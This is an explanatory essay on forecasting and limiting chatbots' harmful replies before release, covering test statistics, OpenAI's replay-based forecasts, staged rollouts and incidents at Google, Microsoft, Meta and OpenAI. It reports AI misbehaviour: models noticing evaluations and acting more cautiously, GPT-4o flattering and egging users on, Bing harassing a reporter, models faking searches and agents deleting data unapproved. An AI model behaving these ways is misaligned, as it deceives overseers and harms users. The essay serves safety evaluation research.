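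Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. On the toxic messages, this cut the squared error to about a third. They caution that a model can learn to score better without becoming safer, for example by moving the offensive word later in the reply.

### The chance of a new kind of failure

Developers usually find a fault, repair it and test again until the result looks good, rather than running one trial of a fixed length. This can make the rule of three misleading. At a true rate of 0.003 per cent, a batch of 100,000 independent conversations has a 5 per cent chance of being clean. If the company runs ten batches and its repairs achieve nothing, it still has a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one clean batch, and reporting that batch without the other nine would be misleading.

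*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the probability that the next conversation will contain a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it. The developer can define a failure as new if none of its existing repairs would have stopped it.

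The method works like a series of bets that this probability is below a chosen limit. Each new kind of failure loses money, and each conversation without one wins a little. While the probability is above the limit, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so a large profit is unlikely. Once the original stake has grown 20-fold, the developer can stop testing with 95 per cent confidence that the probability has fallen below the limit.

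Li and colleagues tried this on a collection of about 5,000 sessions with AI coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that fewer than one in ten further sessions would contain a new kind of failure. Using a model grader, checked against correct labels on a sample, reduced the number of correct labels needed from 3,045 to 896 but increased the number of sessions to 8,943. Harmful chatbot replies should be much rarer than coding failures, so a developer would set a far lower limit and need many more conversations. The bound also treats all failures alike, however much damage they do.

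### What more testing cannot fix

These calculations all deal with sampling error, the difference between the rate in the trial and the rate the same employees would produce if they continued forever. A longer trial reduces sampling error, but if the same people keep doing the same things, it doesn't change mismatch, the difference between that long-run internal rate and the public rate. For example, a trial with only BlenderBot 3's cooperative users would have settled at about half the public rate, however long Meta ran it.

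A clean trial is therefore compatible with almost any rate of harmful replies in public use. If all the harmful replies occur in conversations that employees never have, the trial will be clean however large it is. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user messages and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the messages. The messages came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the tests represent real attacks.

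A developer can correct for a mismatch if it knows the size. Suppose 1 per cent of the 100,000 staff conversations are adversarial, compared with 10 per cent of public ones. In the worst case, all the harm is in adversarial conversations. The 1,000 clean adversarial conversations give an upper bound of 0.3 per cent. Since a tenth of public conversations are adversarial, the overall bound is 0.03 per cent, or 300 a day instead of 30. If employees made half of the same 100,000 conversations adversarial, the worst case would be that all the harm is in ordinary conversations, and the bound would be 54 a day.

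Li and colleagues use a similar correction, which works only if the developer knows how much more common each kind of conversation will be in public than in the internal test, and if that ratio is bounded. The ratio is unbounded for conversations with children, because the internal test includes none. The correction also assumes that conversations of the same kind carry the same risk in both settings, which is false if employees give up trying to elicit harmful outputs sooner than hostile strangers do.

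The corrections multiply. For *n* clean conversations, a rough upper bound on the public rate is

3 × *d* × *w* / (*n* × *s*)

where *d* is the design effect, *s* is the share of harmful conversations that the grader catches, and *w* is the largest factor by which any kind of conversation is more common in public than in the trial. With a design effect of 2.9, a grader that catches 80 per cent and a factor of 10, the 100,000 clean conversations allow about 1,090 harmful ones a day. The developer can estimate *d* and *s* from its own records. It cannot learn *w* from its employees, and the best substitute before release is a record of what people typed to earlier chatbots.

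## Forecasting public behaviour by replaying earlier conversations

OpenAI has a very large record of what people typed to its earlier chatbots. Its paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well that record predicts a new model's behaviour. The method, deployment simulation, replays the openings of real conversations to an unreleased model and grades its next replies. The paper compares the resulting forecasts with what the models did after release.

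### How a replay works

Suppose a ChatGPT user asks for some jokes, gets a few harmless ones and then asks for one about Roma people. OpenAI deletes everything after that last request, and the unreleased model writes its own reply, which the user never sees.

OpenAI picks the messages at random from recent traffic, so the sample has roughly the same mix of homework, spreadsheets and abuse as public use. An automated audit first searches the new replies for untracked kinds of misbehaviour. The team then freezes the instructions for a model grader and uses the share of replies it marks as hateful as the forecast. After the release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, using the same instructions.

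A replay therefore gives an estimate of the share of adversarial users, which employee use cannot, but only for people who were talking to the older model. Because the simulation stops after one reply, it misses anyone who gets a refusal from the new model and tries another approach, as the GAO investigators did. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in early experiments, but an average rate can be accurate even if the method misses a few persistent attackers.

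The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and covered four releases: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, including hate, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results.

For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team made its forecasts after the models were released. For GPT-5.4, it registered them on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. GPT-5.4 was already out by then, so OpenAI could not have used the later forecasts to decide whether to launch it.

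### How accurate the forecasts were

The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

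That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-5.4's actual rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000, and any method that identifies which kinds of misbehaviour are common will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

Williams and colleagues tested this simpler method formally. If a forecast gives each reply a probability *p* of being harmful, and *K* of *N* replies turn out to be harmful, the forecast's penalty is

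−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

A lower penalty means the forecast made the actual result less surprising. The simulation had a lower penalty than the previous rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. A few common behaviours largely determined this average. The simulation did much worse on fabricated facts and much better on lying about tools, and the two methods were almost equal on the 11 kinds of disallowed content.

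The previous rate is hard to beat as a forecast because most rates change little from one release to the next. In the typical category, a single model's rate varied more from week to week than the rate changed between releases, though updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. The simulation was closer than the previous rate in only three of the nine categories where the rate changed by less than 1.5-fold, but in eight of the 11 where it changed by more. Developers most need warning of these larger changes, and the previous rate cannot provide it because it is always a forecast of no change.

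OpenAI's usual alternative to the simulation is the set of difficult prompts in its Production Benchmarks. In the 13 cases where the rate of a type of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92 per cent) and the difficult prompts seven times (54 per cent). Three of the difficult prompts' six failures concerned extremism. No model gave an extremist reply to any of these prompts, so they predicted no change, which counted as wrong for all three releases. Excluding extremism, the simulation was correct in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven.

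Failure rates on the difficult prompts also can't be used directly as public rates. GPT-5.4 gave an unacceptable reply to 5.7 per cent of the difficult prompts about hate, but hateful replies made up only 0.039 per cent of its replies to the public. To convert between the two, the team fitted a line to the results of three earlier releases. In six of nine categories, the simulation came closer to the actual public rate than the converted rate did. Its advantage was not statistically clear for the forecasts registered before the launch, and was barely clear for the later ones, after the team had corrected an error in the converted rates.

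### Errors for hate and harassment

Williams and colleagues define hate as abusive, demeaning or violent content that targets protected classes. Harassment covers abuse of any other person or group. The table gives the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Release and category | Previous model | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, hate | 11.4 | 20.2 | 38.0 | 1.9 times too low |
| GPT-5.2, hate | 38.0 | 27.6 | 17.8 | 1.6 times too high |
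| GPT-5.4, hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 times too low |
| GPT-5.1, harassment | 32.0 | 38.6 | 70.4 | 1.8 times too low |
| GPT-5.2, harassment | 70.4 | 29.2 | 56.0 | 1.9 times too low |
| GPT-5.4, harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 times too low |

The rate of hateful replies more than tripled with GPT-5.1, halved with GPT-5.2 and then doubled with GPT-5.4. Each time, the simulation predicted the right direction, and its forecast was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was. The difficult prompts also got all three directions right, and they did the same for harassment, where the simulation wrongly predicted a slight fall for GPT-5.4. A developer concerned only with racism would therefore have learned as much about the direction of change from the difficult prompts, but the simulation also gave a usable rate.

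The forecasts for harassment were too low by nearly the same factor every time, so a developer could correct for it. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast by the average error factor of the previous two would have given about 68 per 100,000, close to the actual 63.4. The same correction would not work for hate, because those forecasts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

If GPT-5.4 produced a million replies a day, the forecast rate would mean 251 hateful replies daily, and the actual rate would mean 390. An error of that size might not change a decision to launch. But both figures include only replies the grader recognises as hateful, so they could match exactly even if the grader missed prejudice against a dialect.

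### The largest error

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Williams and colleagues looked for the causes of such errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own public conversations to GPT-5.4. Because the model and the messages were the same as in real use, any difference in the rates beyond chance had to come from the simulation. Comparing these replays with ones based on GPT-5.2's conversations showed how much the change in users' messages mattered. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

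That is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will type. The team suspects the simulation's main fault was that it generated replies with different software from the public product's, and says it has since fixed this. But all four releases were updates to a product that people already used in settled ways. The first release of a new kind of product, or a wave of press coverage like the one that changed BlenderBot 3's users, could change the messages much more.

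Calculator hacking was also the method's main success in finding a new behaviour. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have caught it before that release. However, it was fairly common, and OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

### Forecasts in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI included experimental forecasts in its system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and more developed ones in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026). It expected GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, to break OpenAI's content rules about as often as GPT-5.5, with two exceptions. It expected sexual content to rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies, and bad replies about mental health to fall from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent.

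The forecast for harassment was 8.6 per 100,000, about a seventh of the rate that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4. This is not good evidence of a sevenfold improvement, because OpenAI had changed its simulation considerably since then and also revises its policies and graders. The same changes meant that OpenAI could not fairly compare its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after that release. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations to the same model, the typical error for disallowed content was 1.2-fold, but this tests only the simulation and not the forecast.

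A forecast is much less useful if nobody can check it afterwards. OpenAI promised to prioritise such checks for future system cards. A developer that keeps improving its simulation could run the old version alongside the new one until the results are available.

Not every card since then has included such a forecast. The forecast OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra in September covered only coding work by its own employees, not hateful replies to the public. The model-safety chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, lists difficult prompts but gives no forecast. Outsiders can therefore compare hate forecasts with results for only three releases, all from the research paper.

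### Evaluation awareness

Another advantage of replays over written tests is that the model is less likely to detect that it is being tested. A model that can detect tests, an ability called evaluation awareness, may behave more cautiously during them, which would make it look safer than it is.

Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2, one of OpenAI's "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they reply. A separate copy of the model read complete transcripts and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. Monitors also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and for any thoughts about how it might be graded or overseen.

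| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector calls the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of alignment | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning considers grading or oversight | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The detector's figure for simulated conversations was 5.1 per cent, practically the same as for real ones. The other two rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations.

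The traditional tests covered coding, mathematics, question answering and attempts to tempt a model into cheating or scheming. None consisted of hostile chat messages, so the table does not show that a model would recognise a test for racism as easily. The detector relied heavily on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of OpenAI's difficult prompts come from real conversations and would lack such clues. Models also thought about being tested much less often when unprompted than they recognised a test when asked.

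Employees' ordinary requests in an internal trial should look like real use, because they are, but their attacks may look like tests. Most of the real conversations that the detector misclassified as tests involved people informally trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork, and an employee with a list of provocations could easily give the same impression. This may do little harm if the model cannot distinguish those provocations from the public's. Clues found only inside the company are a bigger problem. If the system prompt mentions an internal trial, the model can detect that it is being tested in every conversation, which is another reason to give employees the public version.

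Newer models detect tests more often. When Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because it had so little time for testing. Citing the system card, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed still more signs of evaluation awareness.

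Replays may be losing some of their advantage too. In the simulation of employees' coding work, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original conversations. Several models had produced those originals, so the comparison isn't exact, and thoughts about grading and oversight were almost equally common in real and simulated work. OpenAI also checked whether awareness explained Astra's better behaviour. After it removed every case in which either model seemed aware of a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reassuring, but the check could not detect awareness that a model didn't put into words.

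### Why employees' conversations are a poor substitute

A company that already runs a public chatbot can forecast its next model's behaviour by replaying earlier conversations, without asking employees to try the model. A company launching its first chatbot can't do this because it has no public conversations to replay. It also lacks the previous rate, which proved hard to beat as a forecast.

A developer that has deployed its chatbot only internally will have its employees' conversations to replay, but the main study provides no evidence about using them. Williams and colleagues excluded employee traffic from their ChatGPT data, along with business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. They used employ ​ees' work only in a separate experiment, with about 120,000 coding-agent sessions by OpenAI staff. That experiment was meant to predict how a new model would behave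 inside the company.

It seems to work for that purpose. Before GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5.5 in internal use, the simulation suggested that Sol would more often take serious actions that users had not approved, such as deleting data. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored real staff use. Yet OpenAI, which probably has the most experience with such forecasts, warns in the GPT-5.6 card that these results do not directly measure safety outside the company, because internal and external use differ.

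Staff conversations are still useful in a replay because they let the developer test every new version on the same messages. A change in the rate then comes from the chatbot and not from what employees asked that week. The developer can also check the simulation by replaying the trial's conversations to the same model that originally held them and comparing the replay's rate with the original. A large gap would mean that the simulation's forecasts from any other source of conversations are unreliable too.

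### WildChat and simulated users

Public collections of conversations may be the best available substitute. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, to each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. WildChat's creators had offered people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish anonymised transcripts.

Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. If a developer forecasts 25 hateful replies per 100,000, a 2.44-fold error would mean a true rate of about 10 or 61, and a 1.75-fold error would mean about 14 or 44. Individual errors can be larger than these averages. The WildChat forecasts were also right 63.9 per cent of the time about which of two models would behave better, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

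The 2.44-fold error is smaller than one might expect from conversations up to three years old with much weaker models, which suggests that what people ask of a general chatbot changes fairly slowly. The error is also small compared with that of a forecast from employees alone, which could be wrong by any factor.

However, the test was rather favourable to WildChat, because its users were talking to ChatGPT, as were the people whose conversations Williams and colleagues were trying to predict. The researchers caution that WildChat may predict OpenAI's models better than other companies'. A new company with a general assistant could reasonably expect an error somewhat larger than 2.44-fold. WildChat would probably be a poor guide for a companion chatbot aimed at teenagers, because people who agree to publish their chats with a general assistant are unlikely to resemble a lonely 15-year-old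 talking to a fictional friend.

Sample size is a further limit. At GPT-5.4's actual rate, 100,000 replies would include about 39 hateful ones, but chance alone could put the count anywhere from about 27 to 51. Extremist replies occurred at a rate of 4.6 per 100,000, which is too few to compare two versions of a chatbot in a sample this size.

WildChat is open to everyone, so an outside researcher could replay the same conversations to several companies' chatbots and compare their rates of hateful replies, which nobody can do with private records. The graders in the study needed a model's private reasoning only to detect dishonesty and similar faults, so an outsider could judge whether a reply was hateful from the conversation alone.

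A first-time developer could replay both WildChat conversations and its own employees' conversations to the same version of its chatbot. If the chatbot gives hateful replies ten times as often on WildChat, the staff trial has clearly missed something, and the developer can read the WildChat failures to find out what. If the rates are similar, that is some evidence that the employees' conversations were varied enough, but it is not evidence about users who are missing from both datasets.

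Developers can also have a language model play the users. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank does this before it changes its customer-service agents. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests caught failed calls to the bank's software and a faulty configuration. The tests did not cover delays, lasting changes to accounts or the behaviour of the systems behind the agent, because the simulation replaced those systems with invented responses.

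Nubank uses simulated conversations to reject bad versions early, but bases deployment decisions on results with real customers. This seems right, because a simulated racist can only try what the model playing him can generate, and the developer chooses how many simulated users are racist. The harmful-output rate would therefore depend on the developer's guess at the share of adversarial users, which is what the developer was trying to find out.

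## Deciding on release, opening in stages and testing later changes

By the end of an internal trial, a developer may have a harmful-output rate, red-team reports and a forecast. These protect the public only if someone is willing and able to delay the launch because of them.

### Warnings about Bard in 2023

Business Insider reported that in February 2023 Sundar Pichai asked all Google employees to spend two to four hours that week testing Bard, the company's rival to ChatGPT. On 21 March he thanked the 80,000 who had helped, in a memo reproduced in Newsio's *Google CEO tells employees that 80,000 of them helped test Bard A.I* (2023). If each gave the time he asked for, they spent at least 160,000 hours on Bard, about 34 times as long as Anthropic's invited testers spent attacking its classifiers.

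The employees found serious faults in Bard. Bloomberg interviewed 18 current and former workers and reviewed internal documents for an investigation that Insurance Journal also published as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). One employee wrote that Bard's advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another wrote that its answers on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, a third posted a message calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

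In March, according to people familiar with the matter, Google's AI governance lead, Jen Gennai, overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team said Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Google then opened Bard to people who signed up in the United States and Britain, and called it an experiment. On the same day, Pichai warned staff that "things will go wrong", Fortune (2023) reported.

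Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees told Bloomberg that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

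In both versions the warnings reached people who could have stopped the launch, and those people went ahead. That may have been defensible for a limited release, but it is hard to judge because Google has not published any rule, written before the testing, for which findings would have stopped Bard. Bloomberg's account suggests that the rules were getting looser. In December 2022, after leaders had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, Gennai told a meeting that products still had to score 100 per cent on child safety, but that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. These scores measured readiness, so 85 per cent doesn't mean that 15 per cent of replies were biased. Still, it matters to a developer worried about racism that Gennai was willing to relax the standard for fairness but not the one for child safety. Google had already seen a racist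 fault in one of its own products in 2015, when its Photos service labelled pictures of a Black software developer and his friend as "gorillas".

Red-teamers elsewhere describe similar pressure. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who attack or moderate generative AI systems or manage that work. Eleven described red-teaming that began only after developers had finished the software, and four said it came just before release. A serious finding at that point means expensive rework, so managers have a reason to resist it. One tester recalled his boss hinting that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another said furious managers had ordered his team to stop after it exposed a flaw in a weather-prediction system that the defenders could not fix. An engineer at an online retailer said her company did not try to be safe,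 only to avoid being the least compliant firm in the industry, because the second least compliant could escape regulators' attention.

The interviews can't show how common this is, because Ren and colleagues found some participants through other participants, more than half had worked in red-teaming for less than a year, and several of the products were not chatbots. The study still gives a good reason to bring testers in early, while faults are easy to repair. It also complicates the case for in-house attackers, who at Anthropic found a way to produce offensive text that hundreds of crowdworkers had missed. One participant thought that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model look for faults where those colleagues have already built defences.

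### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Managers can also overrule testers in good faith, because the measurements are more favourable than the testers' impressions. OpenAI did this with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before launching a new version of its model. OpenAI ran the model on standard sets of questions, applied its safety tests and had experienced staff talk to it, which it calls "vibe checks". It then ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who received the new version with those of users who had the old one. The standard tests generally gave good results, and users seemed to like the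 new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user reactions, and launched it.

The A/B test relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a reward based on the same kind of ratings to the training. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, so the new fault was likely to register as an improvement. A test like this would be just as poor at detecting some racist replies. Someone who asks for a racist joke and gets one may well press thumbs up, and BlenderBot 3's hostile users hardly ever flagged its replies.

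OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discourage it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the rules devote an entire section to the subject. Such rules cannot stop a launch if nobody measures whether the model follows them.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the company could see a problem. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to consider blocking launches over problems with personality, reliability and similar behaviour, even when A/B tests look good and the only contrary evidence is testers' judgement.

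That seems the right lesson, though one correct warning is weaker evidence for testers' instincts than it appears. If a tester feels that every update is slightly off, the feeling doesn't help distinguish bad updates from good ones. OpenAI has not said how often its testers had misgivings about updates that turned out well. A developer can keep that record, and can also measure whether a vague misgiving is right. Here, staff could have written 200 messages in which a user states a foolish plan, sent them to both versions and counted how often each approved. That would have taken perhaps a day, much less time than the rollback and the explanations that followed.

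### From staff to everyone

A staged release widens access in steps, with a check before each one. The table shows one reasonable sequence for a chatbot that has passed its staff trial.

| Stage | What it adds | What to measure | What should cause a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited testers | Skills, languages and backgrounds that the staff lack | New kinds of failure, and how many attackers reach their goal | A repeatable failure that the policy forbids outright |
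| Waiting list | Strangers with their own purposes and plenty of time | Harmful-output rate by topic, language and length of conversation | A rate above the limit in any large group, or several complaints about the same fault |
| Small random share of traffic | The ordinary mix of users | The same rates, next to those of the current version | A rate above the limit or clearly above the current version's |
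| Everyone | Publicity and coordinated abuse | Classifier flags by the hour, and screenshots on other sites | A sudden rise, followed by a return to the last good version |

People who join a waiting list are keen or curious, and some are journalists looking for a story. Giving the new version to a random share of traffic is therefore the first stage that can estimate the rate of harmful outputs in public use without guessing what share of users are adversarial. A company launching its first chatbot has no traffic to divide, so it would have to admit random batches from its waiting list, which still contains only people who wanted to join. Even a random share of traffic will underestimate coordinated abuse, because if only one account in 100 has the new version, most people who read about a weakness on a forum can't exploit it.

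The limits need numbers. Suppose the developer accepts at most 10 harmful conversations per 100,000 and grades 100,000 conversations at each stage. If the true rate is at that limit, the count will reach 16 or more about 5 per cent of the time and stay at 4 or fewer about 3 per cent of the time. The developer can halt as soon as it finds the 16th harmful conversation, move to the next stage if the full batch contains no more than 4, and otherwise make repairs or collect another batch. This rule halts the release 84 per cent of the time if the true rate is twice the limit, and moves it to the next stage 82 per cent of the time if the true rate is 3 per 100,000. The calculation assumes independent conversations and accurate graders, so the corrections for repeated conversations and missed failures apply here too.

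Opening in stages also reduces the damage from faults that get through. Suppose the public holds a million conversations a day and a fault affects one in 1,000. A full release would produce 2,000 harmful conversations in two days. A release to 1 per cent of the traffic would produce about 10 a day, and a developer that graded them promptly would reach the 16th on the second day.

The GPT-4o update passed a small test with users, so a trial stage is not enough if the developer measures the wrong thing during it. OpenAI also went from that test to all users in only about a day. If it had held the update at 5 per cent of users until the Sunday, the problems might have taken longer to appear, but about 25 million people a week would still have been enough to notice them.

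A company is more likely to hold back a model if doing so doesn't mean cancelling the launch. A company representative told The Washington Post, in an article republished by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI's leaders knew they had little time to test GPT-4o before its original release and agreed on a fallback. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier iteration that it had already tested. Testers could then report a serious fault without being blamed for leaving the company with nothing to launch.

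### Bing Chat's limited preview

Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot attached to its search engine, in stages. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) reports that the company began red-teaming a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with no additional safeguards in the late summer of 2022, and later red-teamed the Bing product itself over many rounds. It also used a model to simulate users in conversations that could turn harmful, and used GPT-4 to label the results. In February 2023 it opened a preview to people from a waiting list, who had to sign in with a Microsoft account.

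The preview soon produced conversations that Microsoft had not planned for. Bing's chatbot told Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, that he was ugly, short and overweight, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023). It told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that it loved him and that he did not love his wife. Most policies would count at least the first of these replies as harassment, though neither was racist.

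A week into the preview, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that 71 per cent of the ratings users left on Bing's AI answers were thumbs up. Microsoft also acknowledged that in conversations of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into replies with the wrong tone. It said that long conversations could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Some people had chatted for two hours. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the company had not expected such long conversations to turn to personal matters.

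Microsoft responded with a cap of 5 exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. Five days later it raised these to 6 and 60, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*, and it eventually allowed 30 per conversation. Like removing Tay's "repeat after me" game, a cap doesn't depend on recognising harmful language. A limit of 5 exchanges prevents any fault that appears only after 15, regardless of the user. It also prevents long conversations that people want for good reasons. But a developer can begin with a low cap and raise it as evidence accumulates, much as Google first let outsiders use LaMDA only for three narrow demonstrations. Microsoft instead started with no effective limit and added one after the bad publicity.

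Mehdi called the bad conversations "literally a handful" among about a million tester previews. That count probably understates the problem, because it compares the known cases with a total made up largely of short exchanges. Microsoft did not give the more useful figure, the share of long conversations that turned hostile. The preview was also very large. Bing's chatbot had a waiting list, but within two weeks Microsoft had let in about a million people, more than most companies could hope to attract with a full release.

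### The argument over learning from public use

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that failures like Bing's would be "impossible to discover in the lab", as Fortune (2023) reported. OpenAI and Meta have made similar arguments. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says that testing cannot predict all the ways people will abuse a system, so a company should release it gradually to more people and learn from how they use it. In an earlier post, OpenAI wrote that people had often misused its language models in different ways from those it feared most. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes this a general principle, "iterative deployment", in which experience with each system helps make the next one safe and society has time to adjust.

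Meta defended BlenderBot 3 in the same way after it repeated antisemitic claims within days of its launch. Joelle Pineau, who led the company's fundamental AI research, said the offensive replies were painful to see but public demonstrations were important for building robust systems. Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations. In *'It is painful to see some of these offensive responses'*, Meyer (2022) thought this fair enough for a clearly labelled experiment, but noted that limiting access to Americans could give later versions an American bias.

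Critics object that the public bears the risk. *For Chat-Based AI, We Are All Once Again Tech Companies' Guinea Pigs* (Mims, 2023) described the public as test subjects in a massive experiment. It added that the first companies to release a chatbot gain a commercial lead, because they collect data that their rivals would have to pay for. Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the experiment to putting a chemical in the drinking water to find out whether it causes cancer. Her research suggests that people form lasting opinions soon after encountering a new topic, so a later correction may not undo what a chatbot has told them. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, pointed out that AI had no standards to meet before release, unlike new drugs and vehicles.

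Not every outside expert agreed. Nathan Lambert, then at the AI company Hugging Face, expected a lot of harm but preferred that a large company run the experiment, since it would at least respond to bad press. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan took a middle position. He told NPR that a company trying to anticipate every interaction may lose to its competitors, and that nobody knows quite where to draw the line, but that Microsoft had clearly not released Bing's chatbot responsibly.

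Bing is a poor example for Scott's claim because a much smaller trial had already found the fault and Microsoft missed the report. During a 2022 test in India, an earlier version of the chatbot told a user that she was "irrelevant and doomed", according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*. She posted the exchange on a Microsoft forum, where another user wrote that the company should fix the bot completely or remove it. A customer service representative replied but did not seem to know what product they meant. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge, said in February 2023 that the chatbot had run in several markets for a year without complaints of this kind, and later acknowledged that his team had missed some. The trial involved outsiders, so it supports limited outside access more than testing by staff alone, though any employee could also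 have asked a chatbot 15 questions in a row.

Microsoft seems to have run this test in India without clearance from a safety board it had set up with OpenAI, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed it. Users in India were test subjects in the critics' sense because nobody had told them which model they were testing.

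The other cases only partly support OpenAI and Meta. Employees noticed Bard's faults, GPT-4o's faults bothered some of OpenAI's testers, and Tay's copying game was simple enough for any hostile employee to find. This judgment partly reflects hindsight, since almost any fault looks easy to find once someone has described it. But in three of these cases people noticed something before the full release, and the company either missed what they reported or gave other considerations more weight.

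BlenderBot 3 is the best evidence for learning from public use, since its conversations with strangers greatly improved its safety classifier. Testing with employees can't show the true share of adversarial users, and employees won't think of many of the provocations that the public will try. This is a good argument for a small public release after private testing, but it doesn't justify using the public to find faults that an afternoon of hostile testing would reveal.

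The charge that the public are unpaid test subjects also fits some cases better than others. BlenderBot 3's users had read a warning and could keep their conversations out of the research data. Most people in Bing's preview had asked to join. ChatGPT's users had not asked for the April 2025 update, and OpenAI concedes that it did not announce the update properly because it expected the change to be subtle. OpenAI plans an optional "alpha" phase before some launches for volunteers who want to give feedback, which would answer part of the objection. But users' consent does not cover the people a racist reply is about, who may read it on a social network without ever having opened the chatbot.

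### Why approval of one version does not cover the next

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. It was released to the public in 2023, and its antisemitic replies in July 2025 followed later changes to the chatbot, so no testing before the first release could have prevented them.

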